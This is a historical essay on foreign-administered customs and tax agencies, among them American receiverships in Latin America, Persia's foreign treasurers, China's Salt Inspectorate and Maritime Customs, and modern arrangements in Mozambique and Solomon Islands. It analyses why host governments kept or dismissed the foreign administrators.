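Lenders were still pleased. Mitchener and Weidenmier (2004), in *Empire, Public Goods, And The Roosevelt Corollary*, found that bond prices of countries in the American sphere of influence rose by 74 per cent in the year after President Theodore Roosevelt announced in 1904 that the United States would police the region. They also found some evidence of better fiscal management, which they attributed to less conflict in the region. They attributed the debt settlements more to gunboats and fear of losing sovereignty. Their study covers the whole policy, and most countries in the region never had an American collector. Peace and the threat of force could therefore have produced these gains without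 any improvement in the customs houses.

Receiverships may have made borrowing cheaper for some governments. According to Arroyo and Maurer's figures, the Dominican Republic paid 5.5 per cent in May 1928, while Guatemala, which had refused a receivership, paid 7 per cent. But Costa Rica, where no American collected taxes, paid only 3.7 per cent.

### New taxes in Bolivia, old habits in Panama and Cuba

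Bolivia had a serious corruption problem for the Americans to fix. State Department officials reported that the finance minister kept a fifth of all taxes collected. Under a 1922 loan, Bolivia gave control of much of its revenue to a Permanent Fiscal Commission, and New York banks appointed two of its three members. When the president hesitated to go through with the loan, the American secretary of state warned him that the country's credit might collapse.

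Revenue then rose quickly. Annual mining taxes more than tripled between 1923 and 1926, from $557,000 to $2 million. Arroyo and Maurer attributed about 33 per cent of the total revenue increase in 1923 and 1924 to transfer taxes from the incorporation of one large mining company, Patiño. Taxing mines on their gross revenue instead of their profits contributed another 18 per cent, as did higher export taxes. Good luck and new taxes thus accounted for more than two thirds of the increase. Revenue had also been rising before the commissioners took control, which they did at the start of a tin boom.

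The commission also audited the large mining companies every year. It claimed 9.7 million in local currency in back taxes and collected 5.2 million, only 2.4 per cent of its total revenue between 1923 and 1930. That share probably understates what the audits achieved, because a company that expects an audit is more likely to pay what it owes. Even so, Bolivia is a poor example of foreigners making an existing tax system work better, which the foreign chiefs of China's Salt Inspectorate did.

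In Panama the government worked around its American fiscal agent, Addison Ruan, who was supposed to have complete control of the treasury. In 1919 President Belisario Porras borrowed $150,000 from the United Fruit Company, secured by the banana export tax. He then passed a law that let ministers draw money from the treasury without going through Ruan. When the Americans protested, Porras declared Ruan's office unconstitutional, although he had signed the law creating it. American pressure made him back down, but officials kept finding ways around Ruan, who resigned in late 1922. His successor, Walter Warwick, let the government do much as it liked. The government bought expensive new cars for the president, the cabinet and Warwick.

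Cuba's American governor, Charles Magoon, had far more power than a customs receiver, because the United States took over the whole government in 1906. He still gave government jobs, including some with little or no work, to rival factions to prevent another revolt. Patronage was as useful to him as it had been to Cuban politicians, although the American theory assumed that an outsider would have no use for it.

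Arroyo and Maurer conclude that the foreigners disrupted these offices' informal ways of working without putting anything effective in their place. That explanation fits Panama and Peru better than Nicaragua, where they give the simpler reason that rebels had not been raiding the customs houses, so keeping rebels out brought no extra revenue.

### The president of Peru asks for an American

Few governments wanted foreign administrators as much as Peru's. President Augusto Leguía hoped to put an American in charge of each branch of the government. In June 1921 he asked Washington to name someone to run the customs, and he let the State Department decide the appointee's powers. He pressed the request until September, when the State Department announced that it would nominate William Cumberland, an economics professor from the University of Minnesota.

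Cumberland received a salary of $16,000, a weekly meeting with the president and a seat on the board of the central bank. His contract let him revise the collection system and bring in four American assistants, but he could only propose the appointment, transfer or dismissal of customs officers. Abad and Maurer, however, credit him with power over all appointments. He needed Peruvian officials to carry out his decisions, and they often ignored him.

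Importers did not pay what the tariff required. Cumberland later recalled that what they paid was "a matter of bargaining with Peruvian officials". Men he had dismissed stayed at work and lived on bribes instead of their salaries. When he fired one official for taking bribes, the man challenged him to a duel. Cumberland also discovered that officials were reducing the silver in coins, but he could not stop them.

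Another scheme involved schoolteachers, whom the government paid in vouchers. They took the vouchers to their local congressman, who exchanged them for cash and kept a quarter of the money. When Cumberland found out, the politicians offered him a share. He left in 1924 to run Haiti's finances.

Much of this comes from interviews that Cumberland gave in 1951, when he had good reason to blame other people for his failure. The revenue figures at least fit his account, since Peru's other revenues grew rapidly while customs receipts did not pass their old peak. In Cumberland's view, Leguía wrecked the country's finances as thoroughly as if he had been taking bribes. Leguía had invited an honest collector, but he still needed the congressmen and officials who profited from the old system.

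### Naus, Shuster and Millspaugh in Persia

Persia's government also sought foreign administrators. Russia put pressure on it from the north, and Britain, which ruled India, was the strongest power in the Persian Gulf, so the government tended to look for officials from countries that seemed less threatening.

In 1898 Persia hired Joseph Naus and two other Belgians to reorganise its customs, which it had been farming out to private bidders. Naus replaced the tax farms with salaried officials and uniform procedures, and revenue rose sharply. In 1900 the government pledged the customs duties, except those of Fars and the Gulf ports, as security for a Russian loan. Naus later took on other offices, including the ministry of posts, and helped negotiate a new tariff that Persian merchants thought favoured Russia.

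Merchants disliked Naus because he made it harder to evade duties and because they believed his officials charged them more than they charged foreigners. Religious leaders found another grievance in 1905, when a photograph circulated of Naus dressed as a Muslim cleric at a fancy-dress party. That spring merchants closed their shops and took sanctuary at a shrine outside Tehran to demand his dismissal. The shah's government stalled, and the protests grew into the Constitutional Revolution, which gave Persia a parliament in 1906. Early in 1907 the new parliament forced Naus out.

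Naus raised customs revenue, as the American theory expected of a foreign collector, but his success made him more enemies because the extra money went to a court that many Persians distrusted and to payments on Russian loans. After Persia got rid of him, other Belgians went on running the customs and Persia kept the revenue, much as China's customs office had continued after Lay's dismissal.

Persia's parliament itself chose the next foreigner, Morgan Shuster, an American lawyer who had worked in the customs services of Cuba and the Philippines. He arrived as treasurer-general in May 1911, and within weeks parliament gave him control over the state's revenue and spending. He began to organise an armed treasury police to collect taxes from landowners who had been refusing to pay. He also insisted on authority over the Belgian customs officials, some of whom resisted with Russian support.

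Russia had little wish for a solvent Persian government that did not depend on it. The crisis came that autumn, when Shuster's police seized the property of a rebel prince, a brother of the deposed shah, and Russian consular officials tried to stop them. In late November Russia gave Persia 48 hours to dismiss Shuster and demanded that it hire no more foreigners without Russian and British consent. Britain, which had agreed with Russia in 1907 to divide Persia into spheres of influence, did not protect him. Parliament rejected the ultimatum. As Russian troops advanced, the cabinet closed parliament in December and accepted the terms. Shuster left in January 1912, and Joseph Mornard, the Belgian head of the customs, took over the treasury.

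Shuster had parliament's support, which Naus never had, but he held his post for only about eight months, too short a time to prove that his methods would have worked. In *The Strangling of Persia* (1912), he naturally blames Russia and Britain for his failure. But events support him on the main point, since parliament wanted to keep him and a foreign army made that impossible.

A third attempt began in 1922, when Persia hired Arthur Millspaugh, a former State Department economist, as administrator-general of finances. Russian pressure had eased after the revolution of 1917, and the war minister, Reza Khan, was bringing the provinces under central control. Landowners and tribal leaders who had ignored earlier tax collectors now faced an army. Millspaugh brought the budget much closer to balance and helped introduce a sugar and tea monopoly to finance a railway without foreign loans. Some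 of the credit for the revenue belongs to the Persian government, which was willing to use force, much as Black Sea patrols had helped the Ottoman debt administration.

Reza Khan made himself shah in 1925. He wanted money for his army and did not want a foreigner deciding how much he could spend. In 1927 Millspaugh and the government failed to agree on new terms, and Millspaugh left. The government went on to build the railway with the revenue from sugar and tea. It now had a working tax system, which Millspaugh had helped to organise, and could manage without him.

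### How hosts ended the arrangements

American receivers were often easier to remove than the theory of dependence suggests. While the Dominican treaty was still before the Senate, a quarrel within the Dominican government led to serious unrest, and Washington refused to take sides. The U.S. State Department's telegram to its envoy, *The Secretary of State to Minister Dawson*, allowed American troops to protect the collectors only as long as the Dominican government wanted them to stay.

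Ecuador ended its arrangement soon after gaining the US recognition it wanted. Army officers had seized power in 1925, and the United States refused to recognise their government. They invited an American financial mission and later put William Roddy, who had worked in the Nicaraguan customs, in charge of Ecuador's customs. The United States recognised the government in August 1928, and a new constitution removed Roddy's authority the following year. According to the 2013 paper he stayed on as an adviser, but in the 2021 study's account the Ecuadorians sent the Americans home. In both accounts the government took back control within about two years, and neither mentions any reprisal.

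Under the dismissal condition, Ecuador had little to lose by taking back its customs. The agency had produced little benefit that a local office could not match, and recognition had removed the main threat. Even a government that valued control only modestly would have gained.

Lenders had alternatives to a foreign collector. Under a 1926 loan, Honduras pledged a 3 per cent tax on exports. Exporters paid it by buying stamps from the National City Bank in New York, and the United States agreed to turn away Honduran goods that arrived without the stamps. Creditors could thus be paid without placing Americans in Honduran customs houses. A government that could offer such security had less reason to fear losing access to credit if it dismissed a foreign collector.

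The longest receiverships were in countries that American troops had occupied. The marines left the Dominican Republic in 1924 and Haiti in 1934, but American officials kept control of Dominican finances until 1941 and of Haiti's revenue services until 1947. Both countries still owed money on bonds whose terms kept the Americans involved. Haiti's receivership lasted more than thirty years, although the Americans there were little better at collecting revenue than the Haitians they replaced.

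## Attempts to remove foreign tax agencies in China, 1911–1950

Ecuador could end its receivership without losing much because the Americans had brought in little that a local office could not match. China is a harder test. In 1927 two rival Chinese governments each moved against a foreign-run agency with a strong record. The government in Beijing dismissed the Inspector General of Customs. The Nationalists, advancing from the south, closed the offices of the Salt Inspectorate, a newer agency that collected the salt tax, but began reopening them the following year.

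### A loan secured on salt

After the revolution of 1911 brought down the Qing dynasty, the provinces stopped sending taxes to Beijing. Yuan Shikai, the general who became president of the new republic, needed money to pay old debts and fight opponents in the south, but lenders already had a claim on the customs revenue. In 1913 he borrowed £25 million from a group of foreign banks. *From Colonial India to Semi-Colonial Republican China* (Strauss 2023) explains that the banks took the salt tax as security because it was the only other tax that existed, at least in principle, throughout the country. Yuan agreed to let a new Sino-Foreign Salt Inspectorate, nominally part of his finance ministry, collect the tax.

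Republicans in the south opposed this Reorganisation Loan, and Yuan used the money to defeat them. The Inspectorate therefore had supporters and opponents before it collected any revenue.

Its first foreign head, Sir Richard Dane, had been India's chief commissioner of excise and salt. He knew no Chinese and nothing about local salt arrangements, but he got on well with Chinese officials who wanted to reform the tax. In Strauss's account, he simply claimed the right to collect the tax and send it to the banks, and neither the banks nor the government could stop him. The government did at least consent in October 1913, when, according to the Press Association's *China's Salt Revenues*, the finance minister agreed to let Dane's district officers receive the revenue directly and to publish detailed returns.

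### One tax at the salt works

Under the old salt tax, officials had divided China into districts, and salt from one was not supposed to cross into another. In most districts licensed merchants held a monopoly and farmed the tax. Salt could be taxed when it left the works, when a merchant moved it and when he sold it, and again at provincial borders, so villages far from the works paid the most. Smugglers carried untaxed salt along the rivers at night, and in many areas their bribes were the Salt Police's only regular income.

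Dane wanted to tax salt once, as workers weighed the bags at the works, and then let merchants sell it wherever they liked. His officers could then concentrate on watching the works, and a merchant who had paid there had no later taxes to evade. The Inspectorate never abolished all the merchant monopolies, but it moved many districts towards this system.

It also had to keep its own officers honest. Dane's agency deducted its costs before passing the tax on, so it could pay its staff much more than other Chinese offices did. After the first round of hiring, Chinese recruits could enter only at the bottom, through an open examination, which made it hard for a minister to place a relative in a good post. Middle-ranking and senior officers moved to a new district every three or four years, and even junior staff moved around within their district. The Inspectorate immediately dismissed anyone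 it found guilty of corruption.

Under the most unusual rule, a Chinese and a foreign official jointly held each of the top forty or so posts, with equal authority. Both signed the accounts, so neither could falsify the figures without the other's help. The arrangement also gave Chinese officials practice in running a district, which Hart's customs service had denied them.

Strauss describes an office with rules even for the size of salt bags and the inspection of depot roofs, since rain could ruin the stock. One of the former employees she interviewed in Taiwan in 1989 told her that the system seemed rigid but that people did follow the regulations. These men had reason to be proud of their old service, so the revenue is better evidence than their accounts, because the banks received the money and could count it.

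| Year | Net salt revenue, millions of Chinese dollars |
|---|---|
| 1914 | 60.0 |
| 1915 | 69.3 |
| 1916 | 72.4 |
| 1917 | 70.6 |
| 1918 | 71.6 |
| 1919 | 80.6 |
| 1920 | 79.1 |
| 1921 | 78.0 |
| 1925 | 73.6 |

Nobody had expected so much revenue. In 1915 interest on loans took only $11.8 million of the $69.3 million. Another $23.8 million went to the customs service to help pay the Boxer indemnity, and the government received a surplus of $27.5 million. By 1917 the surplus was $68.6 million. Net revenue had barely changed, so the Inspectorate was not responsible for all of that growth. The price of silver rose during the First World War, so China needed less of it to pay debts fixed in gold, and customs revenue could cover more of the payments.

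It is harder to say how much more the Inspectorate collected than its predecessors, because much of the old salt tax had stayed with merchants and provincial officials, and Beijing's receipts before 1911 are therefore a poor measure of what people had paid. Of Dane's methods, direct collection and the simpler tax probably produced the early gains, while the staff rules helped to preserve them. Revenue was already high in 1914, when most of the staff had joined without an examination and few could have completed a rotation. Strauss thinks the first foreigners probably owed their posts to a mixture of connections, tax experience and the nationality of the creditors.

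The finance ministry's own salt office, the Salt Division, had no field offices, no power to collect the tax and no separate money to pay its officials. It soon became what Strauss calls a "hollow shell". The argument about dependence predicts this decay of native capacity, but Chinese inspectors were learning the same work, with more authority, inside the Inspectorate.

### Soldiers and the surplus

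After Yuan died in 1916, regional warlords fought over the country for the next decade. Whoever held Beijing had foreign recognition and could claim the salt surplus, but those who held the salt districts could take it by force.

The Inspectorate had no army to stop provincial authorities and military leaders from taking revenue. The foreign secretary, Sir Austen Chamberlain, told Parliament that they kept or seized $33 million of the $73.6 million in net revenue in 1925, or 45 per cent (Hansard, 1926). That left $40.6 million for the foreign banks and Beijing together. In 1926 Sun Chuanfang, who controlled five provinces around the lower Yangzi, announced that he would keep the salt revenue until the capital had a stable government. By March 1927, according to Hansard (1927), money was arriving from only Shanxi, Tianjin and Shandong.

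Collection held up well considering that warlords sometimes robbed the salt districts at gunpoint. But by then an honest, well-run agency was collecting money for whichever general had troops nearby. F, the surplus in the dismissal condition, depended both on the quality of the inspectors' work and on who controlled the roads and salt works.

### The Nationalists close the offices and reopen them

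In 1926 the Nationalist party, the Guomindang, set out from Guangzhou to reunite China and end foreign privileges. Its soldiers shut the Inspectorate's offices as they took territory. The agency was an obvious target because foreign banks had imposed it and foreigners headed it.

Besides nationalism, the Nationalists had a financial reason to close the offices. The Inspectorate was supposed to send its surplus to Beijing, which they were fighting. For the Nationalists F was zero, and leaving the offices open would have given captured revenue to their enemies. Under the dismissal condition, removal was worthwhile even if their own men collected the tax badly.

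The Nationalists controlled the salt works and could shut the Inspectorate's offices, but they could not stop its foreign head, Hussey-Freke, from raising doubts about the security they offered lenders. In July 1927 their government in Nanjing planned to borrow $60 million, about £6 million, in Shanghai on the security of the salt surplus. Chamberlain told Parliament that Hussey-Freke had announced in the Chinese press that the loan would break the agreement of 1913 and had warned the public against it (Hansard (1927)).

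The government soon changed course. It negotiated with Hussey-Freke's office and ordered the four district inspectorates in its territory to reopen from 1 February 1928. In April, a British minister reported difficulties in carrying out the agreement and did not know whether Nanjing had made any loan payments (Hansard, 1928).

The worst dispute came in June, as the Nationalists took Beijing and Tianjin. They ordered the inspectors at Tianjin and Chefoo, a port in Shandong, to stop all payments from 3 June and deposit their collections in Chinese banks, where an officer from Nanjing would control the money. Chamberlain complained that these orders ignored the foreign head's authority and broke the loan agreement (Hansard (1928)). The orders left both offices open, and Nanjing wanted the inspectors to keep collecting, but for the Chinese treasury.

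In September the British, Japanese and French legations urged Nanjing to restore the Inspectorate to its proper work, according to British Official Wireless's *Note to Nanking*. Under the eventual compromise, the Inspectorate returned throughout Nationalist territory with its own examinations, pay scales and rules, but the finance ministry took over the transfer of money to the foreign banks. The agency also got a slightly different name and came more clearly under the ministry.

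According to Strauss, the Nationalists restored the Salt Inspectorate because their finance officials realised they could not afford to lose a dependable tax that went straight to the central government. Customs duties usually brought in more, but they fell whenever trade did, whereas people bought about as much salt in bad years as in good ones.

Diplomatic pressure is another possible explanation, because Nanjing hoped for recognition and better treaties. This pressure probably affected the terms and the treatment of the loans, but it explains less well why Nanjing gave the revived agency so much freedom. A government acting only out of fear could have paid the bondholders and kept the offices weak. Instead, the finance ministers of the 1930s protected the Inspectorate from politicians who attacked it and from the personnel ministry, which objected to its separate appointments and salaries.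 The Inspectorate opened offices as far away as Yunnan, in the south-west, and formally took over the Salt Police, although the two remained separate in practice.

The closure also gave the Nanjing government a rare chance to observe N, the yield of a native replacement. The trial was short and took place during a war, so it was hardly a fair test. But Nanjing reversed a popular nationalist measure, which suggests that its finance officials thought N was well below what the Inspectorate could deliver.

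Two other terms had changed by then. F was no longer zero, because Nanjing would receive the salt surplus once it was the central government. Nanjing also had less to gain by dismissing the agency. It placed a high value, V, on controlling its revenue, and the settlement gave it much of that control by letting it handle the money itself while the inspectors stayed. The choice between keeping an agency and abolishing it had left out this third option, which Nanjing found only after closing the offices.

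The salt case is therefore strong evidence for welcomed dependence but weaker evidence that a competent agency cannot be dismissed. Nanjing dismissed the salt agency, then invited it back on better terms, with most of the foreign inspectors still in their posts.

### A Chinese copy

The finance ministry's officials admired the Inspectorate enough to imitate it. In 1932 they set up a Consolidated Tax Administration to tax factory goods, with district offices, a competitive entrance examination, regular staff transfers and central control. They also merged a confusing mix of older levies into one tax on each product, much as Dane had wanted a single tax on salt.

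Strauss judges the copy a success. The new administration had a limited number of factories to cover, so it could send well-trained officers to each one to assess the goods on the spot. The ministry then tried the same approach with an income tax and failed, because even with good pay and strict examinations it could not recruit enough officers to check so many scattered incomes.

These results show that a Chinese ministry could reproduce the Inspectorate's methods without the backing of a foreign consortium, at least for a tax that officers could collect at a few known places. By the mid-1930s Chinese officials had also spent two decades as joint heads of the salt districts. N for the salt tax was probably close to F by then, so Nanjing could have removed the remaining foreigners without losing much revenue, but it let their number fall only slightly.

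### The people who made earth salt

The treasury's satisfaction did not show how taxpayers felt. On the North China plain, poor villagers with salty soil extracted salt from it and sold the salt for extra income when harvests failed. Earlier governments had been unable or unwilling to tax this earth salt. The Nationalists tried to control it, and tax police went into the villages to seize it.

Strauss cites the historian Ralph Thaxton, who found protests in the region almost every year:

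- In March 1932 about 3,000 people marched to the town of Puyang.
- In May 1933 some 15,000 joined a procession in Hua county, Henan.
- That July 20,000 protested in Dongming, Shandong.
- In August 1934 several thousand took part in a struggle in Daming county, Hebei.
- In April 1935 6,000 salt makers protested in the town of Nanle, Hebei.

Some local merchants and minor gentry sided with the villagers. The protesters were mostly defending their right to make salt and sell it in an open market. Dane had also favoured free trade in salt, but only after the government had taxed it. For these villagers, the tax could wipe out their earnings.

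The Inspectorate threatened the living of villagers who depended on untaxed salt, whom a less efficient tax office had left alone. Strauss remarks that nobody could guess from the Inspectorate's records that the tax was unpopular. The records covered collections, costs and compliance with the rules, and the campaign against untaxed salt looked like progress by all three standards. The finance ministers who valued the agency so highly would have learned little from its reports about its effects on the villages.

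The Communists encouraged the protests and won local supporters through them, but Strauss finds no evidence that the salt tax played an important part in their eventual victory. The protests stayed local, and newspapers in the big cities did not cover them. Once in power, the Communists abolished the old tax but took over the salt works, and Strauss thinks they extracted at least as much from the people who worked there.

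### The Inspector General as guarantor of Chinese bonds

The customs service was much more firmly established than the Inspectorate. When the 1911 revolution put the customs duties at risk, the service's chief, Francis Aglen, obtained permission to collect them as well as assess them, and to pay the foreign creditors himself. His predecessor, Hart, never had this power. Aglen deposited the money pledged to foreign loans with the Hongkong and Shanghai Bank and, at first, with a Russian and a German bank too.

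Customs revenue doubled from about 40 million taels in 1912 to 80 million in 1926, mainly because trade grew. These revenues were probably the largest single source of income for the Beijing government, which was losing its land tax to the warlords, according to Ma's *The Rise of a Financial Revolution in Republican China in 1900-1937* (2017).

Ma is more interested in how Aglen's control of this money helped China borrow from its own people. Earlier dynasties had seldom borrowed from their subjects in any modern sense. They demanded contributions, and lenders could not force an emperor to repay. In 1914 the Beijing government set up a National Loan Bureau, whose board included Chinese and foreign bankers and customs officials. The bureau arranged for the taxes securing each bond to go directly into a special account that the government could not access. Aglen controlled the revenue set aside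 for the bonds, which almost gave him a veto over new borrowing.

Chinese bankers had good reason to want such a barrier. In 1916 Beijing, short of money, ordered its two main banks to stop exchanging their notes for silver. The Shanghai managers of the Bank of China refused. They had friendly shareholders and depositors sue the bank in a foreign-controlled court, because Beijing could not dismiss them while the case was pending. Their branch went on paying silver while others suffered bank runs.

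The price of the 1914 government bonds fell sharply that year. It recovered from about 1918 but slipped again as the government took on more debt. Under pressure from banks that held large amounts of this debt, Beijing reorganised its bonds in 1921 and placed more of the revenue backing them under Aglen's control. Prices rose from the end of that year until 1925. The government had also strengthened its repayment fund, so we cannot tell how much of the recovery was due to Aglen's name. Still, the recovery suggests that Chinese investors had more trust in revenue that their own government could not touch.

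The banks became closely tied to this arrangement. About 60 per cent of the domestic debt that Beijing issued between 1912 and 1926 was backed by customs revenue of some kind. Banks could count securities, mostly government bonds, as roughly 40 per cent of the reserves behind their notes. If investors lost faith in the bonds, they might doubt the banknotes too. Ma describes an unusual alliance between the customs service and Chinese and foreign bankers.

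This changed L, the likely loss from more expensive credit or reprisals if Beijing dismissed the Inspector General. L had once depended on foreign bondholders and their governments. By the 1920s, dismissing him would also anger Chinese bankers, from whom Beijing needed to borrow. These bankers relied on a foreigner because he could refuse their government's demands, which is a narrower reason to welcome him than admiration for his accounts.

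### Aglen's dismissal

Beijing could no longer tolerate Aglen's independence when it urgently needed new revenue. At the Washington Conference of 1921–22, the treaty powers had agreed in principle that China could add surtaxes to its low import duties, but they had not settled the terms. On 12 January 1927, the cabinet of Wellington Koo, who served the northern commander Zhang Zuolin, decided to act alone. It ordered the customs service to collect the surtaxes from 1 February, the American minister reported to Washington in *The Minister in China (MacMurray) to the Secretary of State* (MacMurray, 1927). The cabinet promised to spend the money on abolishing internal transit taxes, on unsecured debts and on urgent government expenses, and declared that China would set its own tariff from 1929.

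Aglen refused to collect the surtaxes. The Nationalists controlled much of the south and disputed Beijing's authority, so raising new money for Beijing would have meant taking sides in the civil war. He had recently gone to Hankou to seek an understanding with the Nationalist leaders that would keep the customs service united. A correspondent of The Spectator (1927) in Beijing reported that he had also declined to personally guarantee loans to the northern leaders against future revenue.

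At the end of January the cabinet dismissed him with hardly a day's warning. The bluntness of the order shocked the correspondent, because Chinese governments normally allowed officials to resign on grounds of ill health. Financiers in Shanghai feared that Beijing was about to seize the customs, and holders of Chinese loans worth hundreds of millions of dollars were alarmed, although the cabinet promised that foreign loans and indemnities were safe. The damage cannot be measured from the prices of the 1914 bonds, because the government had paid off those bonds by 1925.

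A compromise followed within days. On 9 February the government's Revenue Council wrote to Aglen as though he had asked to leave. The letter, printed in Hansard (1927), thanked him for his "eminent sagacity and untiring zeal" and noted that he had often said he wished to go home. He would keep the treatment due to an Inspector General for a year, and the council would welcome his observations. His chief secretary, A. H. F. Edwardes, another Briton, took charge of the service. According to *Russia and China*, a press report of that month, Aglen had handed over by 11 February.

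When a member of Parliament asked whether Aglen had got his job back, Chamberlain described the handover and did not demand Aglen's return (Hansard, 1927). Neither a British warship nor a ruined credit market had prevented Beijing from removing the most powerful foreign official in China.

The cabinet succeeded because it dismissed only Aglen and left the service alone. The service kept its staff, its procedures and a British head, so N was almost equal to F and switching caused little disruption. The loan agreements and the promise of 1898 protected the service and its British headship, but not Aglen himself. The Qing court had dismissed Lay in the same way in 1863, under much less financial pressure.

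Dismissing Aglen still did not give Beijing an obedient customs service. The government had its Chinese superintendent at Tianjin collect the surtaxes there and planned to do the same at other northern ports, so it did not have to force foreign officers to take part. It could have done this without dismissing Aglen, so the real aim may have been to remove a man who would not help it borrow.

Foreign debt took up less of the customs revenue than many Chinese believed. According to the Spectator correspondent, about $40 million of the $90 million net revenue went to foreign loans and $15 million to the Boxer indemnity, most of which the powers were by then spending for China's benefit. The remaining $35 million was free of foreign claims, but much of it was owed to Chinese bondholders. Any government that endangered the customs system to gain control of that money would have hurt Chinese investors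 as well as foreign ones.

### From Aglen's veto to a Chinese board

The Nationalists refused to recognise Edwardes, whom their enemies had appointed. After they took Beijing, they kept the service and, at the beginning of 1929, made Hart's nephew, Frederick Maze, Inspector General. Maze was also British, but he owed his appointment to Nanjing and accepted its authority more readily than Aglen had accepted Beijing's.

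Nanjing also reassured Chinese lenders by putting the money for repaying bonds under a Sinking Fund Commission. A private banker chaired it, and Shanghai's bankers had nine seats to the government's five. Each month the Inspector General sent it the customs revenue that secured the bonds. In its first years the government had extorted money from rich bankers and industrialists, but T. V. Soong, who became finance minister in 1928, turned to cooperation after a leading Shanghai banker advised that a good reputation for repaying debts would serve the government better than constant demands for advances.

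Maze's service still supplied the money, but the power to guard it had passed from a foreign official to a mainly Chinese board. Investors could accept the change. Between 1927 and 1931 Nanjing issued nearly twice as much domestic debt as Beijing had in the previous fifteen years, and at the end of 1931 Shanghai's banks held between half and two thirds of Nanjing's bonds. These figures overstate the banks' confidence, because the banks had earlier faced threats and the government had to restructure its debts in 1932 and 1936. Even so, Chinese bankers had evidently cared more about keeping the government away from their money than about having Aglen guard it.

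Nanjing made its largest gain from the customs by changing the tariff. In 1928 the United States and Britain signed treaties that recognised China's right to set its own duties, and the first new tariff took effect in February 1929. Japan agreed in 1930. Customs revenue roughly tripled between 1928 and 1931, mainly because of the higher rates, and no improvement in assessment since 1912 had produced a comparable increase. The treaty limits on the tariff had cost China far more revenue than foreign inspectors could have recovered by making collection more efficient. The same foreign-headed service collected the new duties, so Nanjing gained the money without replacing the collectors.

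In 1929 Nationalist officials also stopped the ordinary recruitment of foreigners, and Ma dates the promotion of Chinese staff to senior positions from the same year. These promotions came when a government that wanted them had gained enough authority to insist on them. A shortage of experienced Chinese clerks had little to do with the delay. Each Chinese officer who learned to run a port raised N, which gave the government more freedom to do without the foreigners.

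War explains much of what happened next. Japan invaded in 1937 and took the main ports, and in January 1939 China suspended payments on the foreign loans secured on customs revenue. After Japan attacked the Western powers in December 1941, it put its own nominee in charge of the customs service's Shanghai headquarters, while the Nationalists ran a separate inspectorate from their wartime capital, Chongqing. In 1943 Britain and the United States gave up their extraterritorial rights. By then most of the threats and promises that had kept the top post in British hands were gone, and that year an American, Lester Knox Little, became head of the Chongqing service.

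By 1949 the dismissal condition clearly favoured removal. Chinese officers could run the customs, so N was close to F. L was small because foreign lenders were no longer receiving their money and the Communists expected little credit from the West. V was very high because the Communists had promised to end foreign privilege. The new government set up its own customs administration in October 1949.

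The salt agency ended in the same upheaval, except for a remnant that kept running the coastal salt works at Tainan, on Taiwan. Little followed the Nationalists to the island and gave up his post in January 1950. His Chinese deputy, Ding Guitang, had stayed in Shanghai and became a deputy head of the Communist customs administration.

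## Foreign administrators invited by governments, 1997–2019

Mozambique, Solomon Islands and Guatemala each gave outsiders authority over customs, police or criminal investigations, at a time when most governments wanted no foreigners in charge of their revenue. By the 1990s lenders could no longer send gunboats, and although all three countries depended on foreign aid, no creditor forced the arrangement on them. Pollsters asked the public about it in Solomon Islands and Guatemala, so we can compare what people there wanted with what their leaders did.

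### Shared sovereignty

In *The Hole in the Whole* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that badly governed states should use such arrangements more often. Under what he called shared sovereignty, a recognised government signs an agreement giving outsiders an indefinite role in some of its own institutions. He suggested commercial courts with some foreign-appointed judges, and central banks whose governors the government and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) would choose together. He cited the Ottoman debt council as a precedent.

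Krasner thought these arrangements would last only if they were self-enforcing, meaning that everyone able to break them expected to lose by doing so. The Ottoman government kept its bargain because it needed loans. Krasner expected modern governments to keep theirs because outsiders would govern better, and better government would win public support. But some of the presidents and ministers able to break such an agreement may lose more from honest government than from unpopularity.

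Aila Matanock argues in *Governance Delegation Agreements* (2014) that a ruling coalition that can no longer keep order or pay its bills may invite outsiders in so that it can stay in power, but it gives up no more authority than it must. In 2003 Australia discussed sending police and officials to Papua New Guinea with legal immunity and wide powers. Papua New Guinea was in better shape than Solomon Islands, and its courts rejected the immunity. The government settled for fewer Australians, who shared decisions with local officials.

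A government's bargaining position can also improve after it signs. In *Sovereignty Sharing in Fragile States*, John Ciorciari argues that outsiders must perform markedly better than the state to earn legitimacy, but that leaders find it easier to withdraw consent as the state recovers. If he is right, a successful agency may become easier to dismiss over time, whereas the argument about dependence predicts that it will become harder.

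### Crown Agents in Mozambique

Mozambique came out of a long civil war in 1992 with a corrupt customs service and a budget that relied on donors. In 1997 the government handed management of customs to Crown Agents, a British firm that had once bought supplies and raised loans for Britain's colonies. The IMF and the World Bank had pressed for reform, and Britain helped pay for it.

The firm put its own people in management posts, and a unit in the finance ministry supervised the contract. The government still set the tariff and received the duties. It also let the managers replace many of the old officers with younger, better-paid Mozambicans, which few heads of the American receiverships could do.

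By the usual account, customs revenue rose by more than a third in the first two years and goods cleared much faster. Trade was recovering from the war, so the firm's work does not account for all of the increase. Nobody seems to have polled Mozambicans about the contract. The best sign that it was welcome is that the government extended it, although donors also wanted the extension.

The first contract was for three years, but Crown Agents stayed until the mid-2000s, in a shrinking role as Mozambicans took over the management. In 2006 the government placed customs under a new national revenue authority. The government could let the foreigners go without upsetting lenders because, as with the restored Salt Inspectorate, the finance ministry already controlled the money.

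Revenue kept growing under Mozambican managers, but the service was corrupt. The economists Sandra Sequeira and Simeon Djankov tracked shipments through the port of Maputo in 2007 and 2008 and found that shippers paid bribes on about half of them. Without a similar count from the Crown Agents years, it is hard to say whether bribery had returned or had never stopped.

### The regional mission in Solomon Islands

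In Solomon Islands, ethnic militias had largely taken control of the police and were extorting money from the treasury. The prime minister, Allan Kemakeza, had relied on one militia for his security until it threatened his cabinet. He asked Australia for help, and in July 2003 the Regional Assistance Mission to Solomon Islands (RAMSI) brought more than 2,000 soldiers, police and civilians to a country of less than half a million people.

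RAMSI's police took orders from their own commanders, and the Solomon Islands parliament voted unanimously to give the mission legal immunity. Foreigners also worked as prosecutors, magistrates and treasury officials. The government reviewed the agreement every year, and parliament could end it by a simple majority.

The murder rate fell from 17.6 per 100,000 people in 2003 to 4.3 in 2004, or from about 80 killings a year to about 20. Matanock took the two figures from different sources but checked that they were comparable. Australia had also refused to come until the worst fighting was over, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. But the rate stayed low until at least 2008, and government revenue grew as tax collection improved.

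In a 2003 survey taken just before the Regional Assistance Mission to Solomon Islands (RAMSI) arrived, 94 per cent of people supported the intervention. That figure measures how badly they wanted help, not how well the foreigners worked. By 2005 most people thought that security, justice and public services had improved, and support stayed above 80 per cent in surveys that RAMSI later commissioned.

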